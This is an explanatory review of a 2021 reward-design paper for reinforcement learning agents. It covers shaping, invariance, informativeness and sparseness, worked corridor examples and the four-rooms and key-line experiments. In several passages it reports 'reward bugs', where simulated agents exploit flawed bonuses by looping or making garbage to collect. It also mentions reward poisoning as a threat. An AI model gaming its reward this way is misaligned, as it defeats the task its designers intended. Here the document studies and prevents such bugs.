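# Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents, by Devidze, Radanovic, Kamalaruban and Singla

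## Why the same task can be taught with different rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A reward function sets those numbers, and for most tasks many different reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. For example, someone who wants a robot to leave a maze can reward it for reaching the exit, with a smaller reward for arriving late, or penalise it for every step it spends inside. The shortest route is best in both cases, so choosing between the two reward functions requires some other criterion. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) consider this choice for a teacher who already knows how to do the task and wants to write rewards for a learner who does not. They want rewards that a learner learns from quickly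 and a person can read easily, without changing which behaviour is best. They call such rewards "explicable".

Rati Devidze, Goran Radanovic and Adish Singla wrote the paper at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Saarbrücken, Germany, with Parameswaran Kamalaruban of the Alan Turing Institute in London. They presented it in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which Singla supervised, reprints the paper as a chapter and explains its background in more detail.

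### States, actions and values

The paper models a task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. The transitions are the probabilities of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. The reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size, and one two steps away for 81%.

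A made-up corridor of four cells, numbered from left to right, shows how these work together. In each cell the agent can move left or right. Moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Moving right in cell 4 takes it out of the corridor, which ends the episode (one run at the task) and gives a reward of 10. All other moves give a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A policy's value in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. In the corridor, the only optimal policy is to go right everywhere. The values of the four cells under this policy are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, and each of the first three is 0.9 times the value of the cell to its right.

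An action value is the same kind of total for an agent that first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. In cell 2, "right" is worth 8.1, while "left" is worth 0.9 × 7.29, or about 6.56, because the agent lands in cell 1 and must walk back.

Q-learning, the method that the learner uses in the paper's main experiments, estimates these action values from experience. The learner keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. After every step it corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

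Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the learner received, s′ is the state it landed in, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. The learner usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to explore.

### Why a reward at the goal is slow to learn from

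The paper's original reward, which defines the task, is non-zero only in goal states. Such a reward is easy to write because the designer only has to state what counts as finishing. It is often hard to learn from, and Devidze gives two reasons. Until the learner happens to receive a reward, it has nothing to learn from and acts more or less at random. Once it receives one, it still has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to the reward.

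Both problems occur even in the corridor. An agent that starts in cell 1 and moves at random takes 20 steps on average to get out, though four are enough. Its first exit raises only one entry in the Q-learning table, the one for "right" in cell 4. If it then walks straight down the corridor, the entry for "right" in cell 3 also rises, because the best estimate in cell 4 is now above zero. The entry for cell 2 rises on the next such run, and the entry for cell 1 on the run after that.

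The delay can severely slow learning in longer tasks, and Devidze and colleagues note that the slowdown is exponential in the worst case. Suppose we change the corridor so that "left" sends the agent back to cell 1 from any cell. A random agent then has to choose "right" four times in a row to leave a four-cell corridor, which takes 30 steps on average. With twenty cells, it takes more than two million.

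Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, found that a good deal of this difficulty can lie in the reward rather than the task. Earlier work had concluded that a learner with no prior knowledge needs at least exponential time to find a goal, even when actions are deterministic, unless the learning method is augmented. Koenig and Simmons proved that either penalizing each action or changing the table's initial values is enough to make the problem tractable. The penalty pushes the estimate for an action the agent has tried below the initial estimate of zero for untried actions, so the agent keeps trying new ones. In the corridor, "right" is still the best move in every cell under this penalty. Two reward functions can therefore have the same optimal behaviour but differ enormously in how long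 a learner takes to find it.

### Teacher and learner

Devidze and colleagues have a teacher design the reward that a learner trains on. The teacher, who has full knowledge of the task, first computes the optimal action values and the set of optimal policies under the task's original reward. The teacher uses these to write the designed reward once, before training, and does not adjust it to the learner's progress. The learner then trains on the designed reward alone, and its final policy must be optimal under the original reward.

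A teacher who has the complete solution could often just copy the policy to the learner if the learner is a program. Teaching through rewards makes more sense when the learner is human, which is the first application the paper gives for readable rewards. A novice in an educational game, a virtual-reality training simulator or a visual programming exercise can't be given a policy directly, but can benefit from a few well-placed points along the way if they can see what the points are for.

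Readable rewards are also useful in robotics, where engineers often specify a complicated job through subgoals or logical rules, which already concentrate the reward in a few meaningful places. The paper also mentions defence against reward poisoning, in which an attacker alters the rewards to steer the learner towards a policy the attacker has chosen. A person can check a short, structured reward function for tampering far more easily than a long table of decimals. The paper tests none of these uses. Its experiments train simulated agents on two navigation tasks.

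### How a helpful bonus creates a reward bug

The obvious way to speed up learning while keeping the reward readable is to pick a few important states by hand and add a bonus there. In the corridor example, the teacher might encourage early progress by adding a reward of 5 for going "right" in cell 2. The new reward function would have only two non-zero entries, and the purpose of each would be easy to see.

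This reward function also ruins the task, because a learner that maximises it never reaches the exit. A learner in cell 2 that heads for the exit collects 5 at once and 10 two steps later, for a discounted total of 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 13.1. If it instead moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 for ever, it collects 5 every second step, for a total of 5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 26.3. Even in cell 4, next to the exit, a learner gets only 10 by leaving but about 21.3 by turning round and rejoining the loop.

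The paper calls such flaws "reward bugs", and they are easy to miss. In this corridor, any bonus below 1.9 would have been harmless, but a teacher can find that limit only by calculating it, and the calculation is much harder in a larger task with several bonuses.

Real experiments have produced the same failure. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported on training an agent to drive a bicycle to a goal (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to drive in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Devidze takes another example from a standard textbook, in which a robot rewarded for collecting garbage can earn more by making new garbage to collect.

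### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle's reward went wrong because it rewarded progress but didn't subtract that reward when the progress was undone. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general fix in 1999. Klassen illustrates it with a small track on which every step has a reward of −1. If each step forward adds a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back total +1, so an agent can keep gaining reward by going back and forth. If each step back also subtracts an extra 3, the two steps total −2, and the agent loses reward by doing this.

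Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a rule. The designer attaches a score Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. A move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the original reward, the discounted change in that score:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This addition leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was, whatever scores the designer chooses. Klassen's proof starts from the Bellman equation, which sets the optimal value of an action equal to its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides and rearrange, and the result is the Bellman equation of the task with the added rewards. Its solution is

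Q_new(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state, not the action, so every action in a given state loses the same amount. The order of the actions, including which is best, therefore doesn't change. For the same reason, a policy that is nearly optimal with the added rewards is nearly optimal without them.

The guarantee holds for any potential, but the gain in speed depends on a good one. The ideal is the optimal state value under the original reward, V\*(s), which the teacher has already computed. With that potential, the designed reward in Devidze and colleagues is

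R_new(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

where R is the original reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In the corridor each action has only one outcome, so the arithmetic is short. "Right" in cell 2 earns 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. "Left" in cell 2 earns 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.539. "Right" in cell 4 earns its original 10, minus the cell's value of 10, and so it also comes to 0.

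| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value under the original reward | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Original reward for "right" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Original reward for "left" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped reward for "right" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped reward for "left" | −0.729 | −1.539 | −1.71 | −1.9 |

A learner no longer gains by looping between cells 2 and 3. If it starts in cell 2 and loops forever, it receives −1.71 on every second step, for a discounted total of −8.1. Walking to the exit gives a total of 0, so it is better by 8.1, exactly its advantage under the original reward.

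Learning has also become trivial, because the action with the highest immediate reward is now the best action overall. An optimal policy collects 0 at every step, so every state has an optimal value of zero, and the reward for an action shows exactly how much worse it is than the best one. "Left" in cell 3 has a reward of −1.71 because turning back there lowers the best achievable return in the original task from 9 to 7.29. A Q-learning table that starts at zero already has the correct value for "right" in every cell, and the first "left" in any cell makes the value for "left" there permanently negative. Apart from random exploratory moves, the learner makes at most one mistake per cell.

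A teacher has to solve the task before writing this reward, since V\* is the solution in numerical form. Designers without a solution can use a rough estimate of V\* instead. In one of the 1999 experiments that Klassen describes, the agent crosses a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A potential based on a rough estimate still preserves the optimal policies, but it no longer guarantees that learning will be trivial.

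For a teacher who does know the solution, the remaining drawback is that the shaped reward is hard to read. The original reward had one non-zero entry, so a reader could see at a glance that the task was to leave by the right-hand end. The shaped reward puts a number in all four cells, and the exit no longer stands out because the move that completes the task has a reward of 0, like every other step to the right. A grid of 49 cells with four moves in each, the size of the paper's first test, needs a table of 196 entries, which would be little help to a novice in a training simulator or to an engineer looking for signs of tampering. Devidze and colleagues therefore look for rewards that are non-zero in only a few states but still speed up learning as much as those few states allow.

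## What invariance, informativeness and sparseness mean

Every designed reward must meet the invariance condition. Sparseness limits how many states may carry a reward, and the teacher sets this limit in advance. Among the reward functions that satisfy both requirements, the teacher looks for the one with the highest informativeness score.

### Invariance

Devidze and colleagues promise that any policy that is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the original one. A teacher can't check this policy by policy, since even the paper's 49-cell grid has about 3 × 10²⁹ policies. The paper instead picks one or more target policies, all of them optimal in the original task, and imposes two conditions on each. Condition C.1 holds for every state s and action a:

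Q(s, a) = R_new(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π(s′))

It only fixes what Q means, namely the action value under the designed reward for an agent that takes a once and then follows the target policy π. The restriction is in C.2, which applies to every action a that is wrong (not optimal) in state s under the original reward:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ_min(s)

An action's optimality gap is how much an agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. δ_min(s) is the smallest gap among the wrong actions in state s under the original reward. In cell 2 of the corridor, the only wrong action is "left", and its gap is 1.539. Its gap under the designed reward must therefore be at least 1.539.

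The earlier bonus of 5 for going right in cell 2 fails this test in cell 3, where "right" is worth 9 and "left" is worth 0.9 × 13.1, or 11.79. C.2 also rules out some harmless bonuses. A bonus of 1 keeps "right" the best move everywhere, but reduces its lead in cell 3 from 1.71 to 0.81. If the teacher changes nothing else in the original reward, C.2 rules out any bonus for going right in cell 2, because the bonus always narrows the lead in cell 3. A teacher who wants to change only cell 2 can penalise going left there instead.

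Devidze and colleagues guarantee a weaker form of invariance than potential-based shaping provides. Every policy that is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the original reward, but some of the original optimal policies may no longer be optimal. If two routes to a goal are equally short, for example, a designed reward may penalise one of them. The learner then always takes the other, which is still optimal under the original reward.

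Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping is the only addition to a reward that is guaranteed not to lead to worse policies, whatever the task. The teacher in ExpRD, the paper's method, can use other changes because it knows all the transitions of one task. For example, it can add a penalty of 1.539 for going left in cell 2 and change nothing else. No potential produces this change, yet "right" remains the best move in every cell.

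### Where two actions tie

C.2 compares the target policy's action only with wrong actions, so it places no limit on equally good actions that the target policy doesn't use. A small task shows how this can go wrong.

Let the discount factor be 0.9. In state u, two actions, p and q, both lead to a goal worth 10. In state v, action c leads to the goal and action d leads to u. An agent in u may choose either action, but an agent in v should choose c, since d only adds a step. Suppose the only target policy takes p in u and c in v, and the teacher adds a bonus of 5 for taking q.

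| Action | Value in the original task | Value with the bonus, if the agent then follows the target policy | Value with the bonus, if the agent then acts as well as it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| p in state u | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| q in state u | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| c in state v | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| d in state v | 8.1 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

Both conditions hold. C.2 imposes no constraint in u, because neither action there is wrong. In v it requires c to beat d by 0.9, and c does, because the value of d under C.1 is calculated assuming that the agent takes p in u. But a learner can take q instead and collect the bonus. The best policy under the new reward therefore goes from v to u, which is worth 12.6, compared with 9 for c. In the original task this is a mistake, because going to u is worth only 8.1 and c is worth 9.

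With ties and a single target policy, the conditions as printed do not guarantee the inclusion the paper claims. They do guarantee it if every state has only one optimal action, or if the teacher makes every optimal policy a target. In the second case, the policy that takes q would also be a target, and d would violate C.2, coming out at 12.6 against 9. But ten states with two tied actions each give 1,024 optimal policies, and the paper uses a smaller set of targets to keep the number of constraints down.

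A simpler repair is to require that the target policy's action also be at least as good as any action tied with it. Devidze's thesis reprints C.2 unchanged, but the matrix version of the problem in its appendix includes this requirement and would rule out the bonus on q. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) requires that every action's value, relative to the target policy's value, be no higher under the designed reward than under the original one. The bonus violates this condition because it raises q from equal with p to 5 above it.

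The flaw is therefore in how the 2021 paper states its conditions, and a teacher can fix it without changing the method. It had no visible effect on the paper's experiments, which used a single target policy. Devidze measured no violation of invariance for any ExpRD reward in the 49-cell task.

### Informativeness

A learner that has seen only a few steps past an action can judge it only by the rewards in those steps. The paper's score measures how well such a short view separates right actions from wrong ones. It starts from the h-step action value, which counts the immediate reward and those of the next h steps:

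Q_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · Q_{h−1}(s′, π(s′))

The recursion starts at Q_0(s, a) = R(s, a), the immediate reward alone. The h-step optimality gap is how far an action falls behind the target policy's action over that horizon:

δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a)

The score compares this with the action's full gap in the original task, written δ(s, a). For one target policy, it is

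I(R) = − Σ max(0, δ(s, a) − δ_h(s, a))

where the sum runs over a chosen set of horizons, all states, and all wrong actions in each state. With several target policies, the teacher adds up their scores. The formula, a negated hinge loss, subtracts any shortfall and ignores any surplus, so a teacher gains nothing by exaggerating a difference that is already clear. The best possible score is 0.

At horizon 1, a learner in the corridor counts only the rewards from its next two steps. In cell 4, "right" earns 10 immediately. In cell 3, "right" leads to the same reward one step later, worth 9 after discounting. "Left" earns nothing within two steps in either cell, so both gaps are larger than required. In cells 1 and 2, neither move earns anything within two steps, so the shortfalls are the full required gaps of 0.729 and 1.539, and the original reward scores −2.268.

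Now add a single penalty of 1.539 for going left in cell 2. The shortfall there disappears and only the one in cell 1 remains, so the score rises to −0.729. Other horizons give different results:

| Reward function | Horizon 0 | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.978 | −2.268 | −0.729 | 0 |
| Original with the penalty in cell 2 | −2.439 | −0.729 | −0.729 | 0 |
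| Potential-based shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty improves the score only at horizons 0 and 1, because a learner that can look two steps past its action can already determine from cell 2 that going right leads to the exit. The choice of horizons therefore affects which rewards look informative. The paper's experiments use horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

Devidze and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping, with the optimal values as the potential, scores 0 in every task and at every horizon. The proof is a short induction:

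1. Under the shaped reward, an optimal action earns exactly 0 at once, so its 0-step value is 0.
2. Suppose the target policy's actions are worth 0 over h − 1 steps from every state. Over h steps they earn 0 now and 0 later, so they are again worth 0.
3. A wrong action followed by the target policy earns its immediate shaped reward and then 0. That immediate reward is the original action value minus the state's optimal value, or −δ(s, a).
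4. The h-step gap is therefore 0 − (−δ(s, a)), which equals the full gap, and there is no shortfall anywhere.

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, define an older measure called the "reward horizon". It is a single whole number for a task, roughly how many decisions a learner must look ahead to find the best first action. Looking ahead that far must be enough in every state that an optimal policy visits from the starting state, a set they call the critical region. They also require that the returns not be so noisy that the better policy is hard to identify.

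In cell 1 of the corridor, the original reward has a reward horizon of 4, because rewards don't distinguish between the agent's two possible first moves until it has had time to reach the exit. Shaping reduces the horizon to 1. The single penalty in cell 2 leaves it at 4, because a learner in cell 1 can't tell its two moves apart any sooner. The graded score does reflect the penalty, so it is more useful than the horizon to a teacher deciding where to put the next reward.

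The h-step value is also easier to optimise than Laud and DeJong's definition, which involves finding the best policy over a short stretch of the task. That policy can change with the reward. The h-step value follows a fixed target policy, so it is a weighted sum of rewards, and a standard solver can handle the resulting problem.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) recommend rewards that create a large gap between the best action and the others, and they separately minimise a measure of how far ahead the learner has to look. Devidze and colleagues combine both goals in one number.

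Laud and DeJong proved that a simple algorithm's learning time depends on the reward horizon and the size of the critical region, but not on the total number of states. Devidze and colleagues don't prove a similar link between their score and learning speed, but their experiments provide evidence for one. The score also counts every state equally, even those a learner would rarely enter. It ignores noise, so two rewards with the same average gaps get the same score even if one is far more erratic.

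Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla also point out that the 2021 score ignores what the learner currently does. It assumes that the learner follows the target policy after its first action, which a beginner doesn't. Their replacement estimates how much a reward would improve the learner's current policy. The teacher can then redesign the reward during training, but has to observe the learner to do so. The 2021 paper's fixed reward can't adapt, but a person only needs to read it once.

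### Sparseness

The paper measures sparseness by counting the states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward. In the corridor, the count is 1 for the original reward, 2 for the version with one penalty, and 4 for the shaped reward. Goal states may always carry rewards, and the budget B limits how many other states can.

The count ignores how many actions in a state have rewards and how large those rewards are. With four actions per state, one goal state and a budget of 5, a designed reward can contain up to 24 different numbers, far fewer than a full table for the 49-cell grid could contain.

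Devidze and colleagues call sparseness "a proxy for ease of interpretability", but in the corridor a reward can be dense and still easy to interpret. The shaped reward there is as dense as possible, yet one sentence describes most of it: moving left is penalized, and the penalty grows as the agent gets closer to the exit. A simpler reward, with 10 for the exit and a penalty of 1.9 for every move to the left, does just as well. It satisfies C.1 and C.2, scores 0 at every horizon, and is easy to understand at a glance. By the paper's measure, it is no easier to interpret than the shaped reward, because both have non-zero entries in all four cells.

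A sparse reward can also be puzzling. Suppose the teacher may use only one cell besides cell 4, no reward may exceed 10 in size, and the score uses horizon 1. The penalty in cell 2 scores −0.729, but the teacher can score 0 by using cell 1 instead, with a reward of −1.71 for "right" and −2 for "left". This works because an agent that goes left in cell 2 receives −1.71 on its next move, and 0.9 × 1.71 equals the required gap of 1.539.

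The new reward satisfies both conditions and is non-zero in only two cells. But it penalises the correct move in cell 1, which a reader would probably take for an error until they traced the route from cell 2. No other single cell can reach a score of 0 here, and cell 1 can do so only with a penalty of at least 1.71 on the correct move. The most informative reward for a given number of states may therefore not be the easiest for a person to follow.

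"Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents" partly accepts this objection by using the word "proxy". Counting states is simple, and it suits tasks in which a few places have an obvious meaning, such as a doorway or the spot where a key lies. A reader can treat a short list of rewards at such places as a list of subgoals, but the count doesn't measure whether the chosen places mean anything to the reader.

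In later work from the same group, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla treat sparseness as one of several structures that can make a reward readable. In their version of the grid task, they divide the cells into ten regions and give all cells in a region the same rewards. Such a reward may be non-zero everywhere, but at most 40 numbers describe it completely. For a task in which the agent must fetch a key before going to the goal, they arrange the rewards in a tree that branches on conditions such as whether the agent has the key. Such a structure could also express the corridor rule that every move to the left is penalised by 1.9.

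We don't yet know whether people find any of these rewards easier to understand. The thesis defines interpretability as how easily humans can understand and diagnose a reward function, but all its experiments use simulated learners. Devidze lists user studies as future work and suggests comparing how well people learn from interpretable rewards with how well they learn from ordinary dense or goal-only ones, for example in surgical simulators.

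## How the method chooses rewards and how well they worked

A teacher who can assign rewards to at most B states must choose which states to reward and how much. ExpRD treats these choices as two nested problems. The inner problem finds the best reward values for a given set of states, and the outer problem searches for the best set. Devidze and colleagues call this "discrete optimization" because a state is either in the set or not. The group uses "bi-level" only for its 2024 method, which adapts to the learner.

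### The best values for a given set of states

The inner problem, P1, starts with a set Z of non-goal states. Its solution, g(Z), is the highest informativeness score that a reward function can reach under three restrictions:

- The reward is zero everywhere except in Z and the goal states.
- Conditions C.1 and C.2 hold, so the target policy keeps its lead over wrong actions.
- No single reward exceeds R_max in size, which is 10 in the experiments.

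A standard solver can find this maximum because the problem is concave. Over the possible reward values, the score has the shape of a single hill, so a solver that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak. The corridor shows why. At horizon 1, the gap between "right" and "left" in cell 2 is

R(2, right) + 0.9 · R(3, right) − R(2, left) − 0.9 · R(1, right)

Because the target policy is fixed, each gap is a sum of rewards multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is linear in the rewards at every horizon and in every task. As a gap widens, its contribution to the score rises linearly until the gap reaches the required size, then stays flat. Each contribution is therefore concave in the rewards, and so is the score, which is their sum. C.2 compares long-run values under the same fixed policy, so the constraints are also linear in the rewards.

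P1 also always has a solution. The original reward satisfies every constraint whatever Z contains, since the teacher can leave the states in Z at zero. The best reward for a given Z therefore scores at least as high as the original reward, and adding a state to Z never lowers the best score.

### Choosing the states

The outer problem, P2, looks for the set of at most B states with the highest g(Z). A teacher who already has an idea of which states make good subgoals can use P3 instead, which maximises

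g(Z) + λ · D(Z ∪ G)

Here G is the set of goal states, D is a function that scores sets of states by prior knowledge, and λ sets how much that knowledge counts. P3 is the same as P2 when λ is zero, while a very large λ means that D alone determines the states and only the values in P1 remain to be found. D must have diminishing returns, or submodularity, meaning that adding a state to a set increases the score by no more than adding it to a subset would.

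The 49-cell grid has 48 non-goal cells, and there are 1,712,304 ways to pick five of them. The paper avoids trying them all with a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no states except the goal states.
2. Add each unused state in turn, on trial, and solve P1 for the enlarged set.
3. Keep the state that raises the objective most.
4. Repeat until the set contains B more states than the goal states.

To choose five cells in the grid, the algorithm solves 230 inner problems. It recalculates all the reward values in each round, so the reward in a state chosen early can change when a later state is added. In the corridor, with horizon 1 and a budget of one, the algorithm would pick cell 1, the only cell that can raise the score to 0.

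### How good the greedy choice must be

A greedy search can miss two states that are useful only together, because neither improves the score much on its own. Devidze and colleagues limit this loss by adapting a proof by Elenberg and colleagues (2018) about choosing variables for statistical models. Let f be the gain in the objective over the best reward that uses only goal states. Then

f_greedy ≥ (1 − e^−γ) · f_best

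Here γ is a lower limit on the "submodularity ratio", not the discount factor. This ratio is the total gain from adding several states separately, divided by the gain from adding them all at once. The greedy set achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain if γ is 1, 39% if γ is 0.5, and about 10% if γ is 0.1.

The theorem gives the formula

γ = κ · (m / M) · d_min² / (d_max² + d_min²)

and each symbol in it stands for an assumption. The theorem applies to a modified score, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared rewards. The curvature of this modified score must lie between m and M. Every unused state must still be able to improve the score, at a rate of at least d_min. In the states already in use, the score may still be rising at a rate of up to d_max, because the constraints can stop a reward from reaching its ideal value. Finally, κ measures how much room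 the constraints leave for a reward in a new state.

None of the three factors can exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees at most 63%. Devidze et al. give no value of γ for either experiment. The experiments also use the hinge loss, whose slope changes abruptly where a shortfall reaches zero, which violates the upper limit on curvature. The theorem explains why a greedy search is reasonable for problems of this kind, but it doesn't establish how close the tested rewards are to the best ones.

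### Four rooms

The first test uses a seven-by-seven grid that walls divide into four rooms, joined by four doorways. The goal is the top-right cell. The learner can move up, left, down or right, but with probability 0.1 it makes a different move from the one it chose. Going right from the goal cell earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other moves earn nothing, and the discount factor is 0.95.

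The learner uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.1, and has at most 50 steps per episode. It trains on the designed reward, but Devidze and colleagues measure its performance by the original reward. They average all results over 40 runs.

Devidze and colleagues compared ExpRD with the original reward, potential-based shaping, and a hand-made reward like one an engineer might write. For the hand-made reward, they weighted the cells by apparent importance: 2 for the goal, 1 for each doorway, 0.5 for the centre of each room and 0.1 for every other cell. They then took the five highest-weighted cells after the goal, which are the four doorways and one room centre. In each of these cells, one optimal action earns +1 and the other actions earn −1. One version of ExpRD must use these five cells, while the others choose their own.

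The last comparison method follows Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015). The teacher solves the task that the hand-made reward defines, uses the resulting values as a potential, and adds the shaping reward derived from it to the original reward.

The table comes from the appendix of Devidze's thesis and is sorted by score. Its last three columns give the number of training episodes the learner needed to reach 25%, 75% and 95% of the total expected reward.

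| Reward function | Rewarded states | Score | 25% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.1557 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made | 6 | −0.1122 | 1,010 | never | never |
| ExpRD, B = 5, expert-chosen states | 6 | −0.1070 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, B = 3 | 4 | −0.0842 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| Shaping built on the hand-made reward | 49 | −0.0797 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| ExpRD, B = 5 | 6 | −0.0709 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
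| ExpRD, no limit | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Potential-based shaping | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

With five states that it selected itself, ExpRD cut the time to 95% from 20,570 episodes to 822, a factor of 25. With three states, learning was still about 14 times as fast as with the original reward. The greedy algorithm picked the doorways without any input marking them as important, so the result is also fairly easy to read as a list of subgoals.

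Learning was still much slower with ExpRD's more readable rewards. Potential-based shaping needed only 15 episodes, while ExpRD with five states needed about 55 times as many. A teacher whose learner is a program and who doesn't need to inspect the rewards would do better with shaping.

The hand-made reward failed completely. In the worst cell, its optimal policy picks a move that is worth 4.84 less than the best one in the original task. No cell in that task is worth more than 10. The likely cause is a loop like the one in the corridor. Ignoring random moves, a learner that steps back and forth through a doorway forever collects +1 every second step. At a discount factor of 0.95, this is worth about 10.3, more than going to the goal. ExpRD removed the bug using the same five cells. Using the hand-made reward's values as a potential also removed it, and brought the time to 95% down to 146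 episodes.

The expert's cells were a poor choice for ExpRD. With them, the agent reached 25% in only 49 episodes but needed 14,252 to reach 95%. The paper calls the results with three states chosen by the algorithm "comparable", but with those states the agent reached 95% more than nine times as fast. The expert's set already contains all four doorways, so rewarding doorways isn't enough to explain why the algorithm's own choices worked so much better.

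### Does a better score mean faster learning?

Devidze et al. conclude from the table that the score is a useful indicator of how fast a learner will converge. The table mostly supports this. Without the hand-made reward, which breaks invariance, seven reward functions remain. They form 20 pairs with different scores, and in 19 of these the reward with the better score reached 95% sooner.

A better score can come with much slower learning. ExpRD with B = 5 scores better than shaping built on the hand-made reward (−0.0709 against −0.0797) but needs 822 episodes rather than 146. Of the two rewards with a perfect score, one needs 15 episodes and the other 90. The hand-made reward scores better than the original one, but the agent never learns the task with it, so the score is a guide only among rewards that already satisfy invariance.

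The choice of horizons may be part of the explanation. The experiments use horizons of 1 and above, so the score doesn't measure whether the immediate reward alone separates right moves from wrong ones. Potential-based shaping built on the optimal values does separate them immediately, which helps a Q-learner because Q-learning passes information back only one step at a time. Rewards in a few doorways can separate moves over 8 or 16 steps, but the learner must still pass that information back through a whole room.

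The tests also used a looser score than the one the paper defines. For one target policy, the version in the thesis appendix is

I(R) = average over horizons and states of [ max over wrong actions of −max(0, δ_min(s) − δ_h(s, a)) ]

The original definition requires each wrong action to have its own full gap, δ(s, a). This version requires only δ_min(s), the smallest gap in that state, which is just 0.0009 in at least one cell. As printed, it also counts only the wrong action with the smallest shortfall in each state. A reward can therefore score 0 even if some wrong actions look nearly as good as the right one.

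The outer maximum may be a misprint for a minimum. A maximum of concave functions need not be concave, so the proof that P1 is easy to solve doesn't cover the formula as printed. A minimum would keep the problem concave and count the worst shortfall.

Devidze also ran the four-room test with the score as the paper defines it, with linear and exponential penalties, and with two other sets of horizons. The designed rewards stayed effective in all of these runs, so the speed-up doesn't depend on the unusual formula. But the thesis reports the runs only as learning curves, with no table showing whether another version of the score would have ranked the eight rewards better.

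### Grouping states in larger tasks

The greedy algorithm becomes expensive as tasks grow. In Devidze's timings on a laptop, for simple tasks with up to 200 states, a single inner problem could take more than 100 seconds, and choosing five states from that many takes hundreds of them. A task with continuous positions can't list its states at all. For such tasks the paper adds a version that groups similar states:

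1. The teacher divides the states into groups and builds a small task with one state per group. Its rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the states in each group.
2. The teacher runs ExpRD on the small task, with all of that task's optimal policies as targets.
3. Each original state receives the reward of its group.

Using every optimal policy as a target also avoids the problem with tied actions in the small task. In the full task, though, the teacher can now promise only a nearly optimal policy. Let ε_R be the largest difference in reward between two states in the same group. Let ε_T be the largest total difference in their probabilities of reaching each group. If averaging also changes the transitions very little, the steps of Devidze's proof limit the loss in value to

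2ε_R / (1 − γ)² + γ · ε_T · R_max / (1 − γ)³

where γ is the discount factor again. (The theorem as printed halves the second term, but the preceding lines of the proof don't support this.) At a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum reward of 10, the limit is 800ε_R + 76,000ε_T. No state in such a task is worth more than 10, so the guarantee is informative only if ε_T is below about 0.0001. The groups would have to be almost perfectly uniform.

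### A key and a goal on a line

The second test applies this version to a learner on a line from 0 to 1. The learner earns a reward of 10 by picking up a key between 0.1 and 0.2, carrying it to the goal area between 0.9 and 1, and then going right. It can go left, go right or pick. Each move covers between 0.065 and 0.085, and there is again a 10% chance of a random action. The teacher groups the learner's situations by which of 20 sections of length 0.05 it is in and whether it has the key, which gives 40 groups.

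These groups are far from uniform. A learner that goes right from 0.51 lands between 0.575 and 0.595, while one that goes right from 0.54 lands between 0.605 and 0.625. Because both start in the same section but end in different ones, ε_T is close to its maximum of 2. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on the loss, and only the experiment can show whether the rewards work here.

The rewards worked well. The first learner used Q-learning on a finer grid than the teacher's, with 200 states, again over 40 runs. It didn't learn the task under the original reward, but learned far faster under ExpRD, both with five rewarded groups and with no limit, and under two forms of shaping based on the grouped task. The result was similar on a grid twice as fine. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of episode counts like the one for the four rooms.

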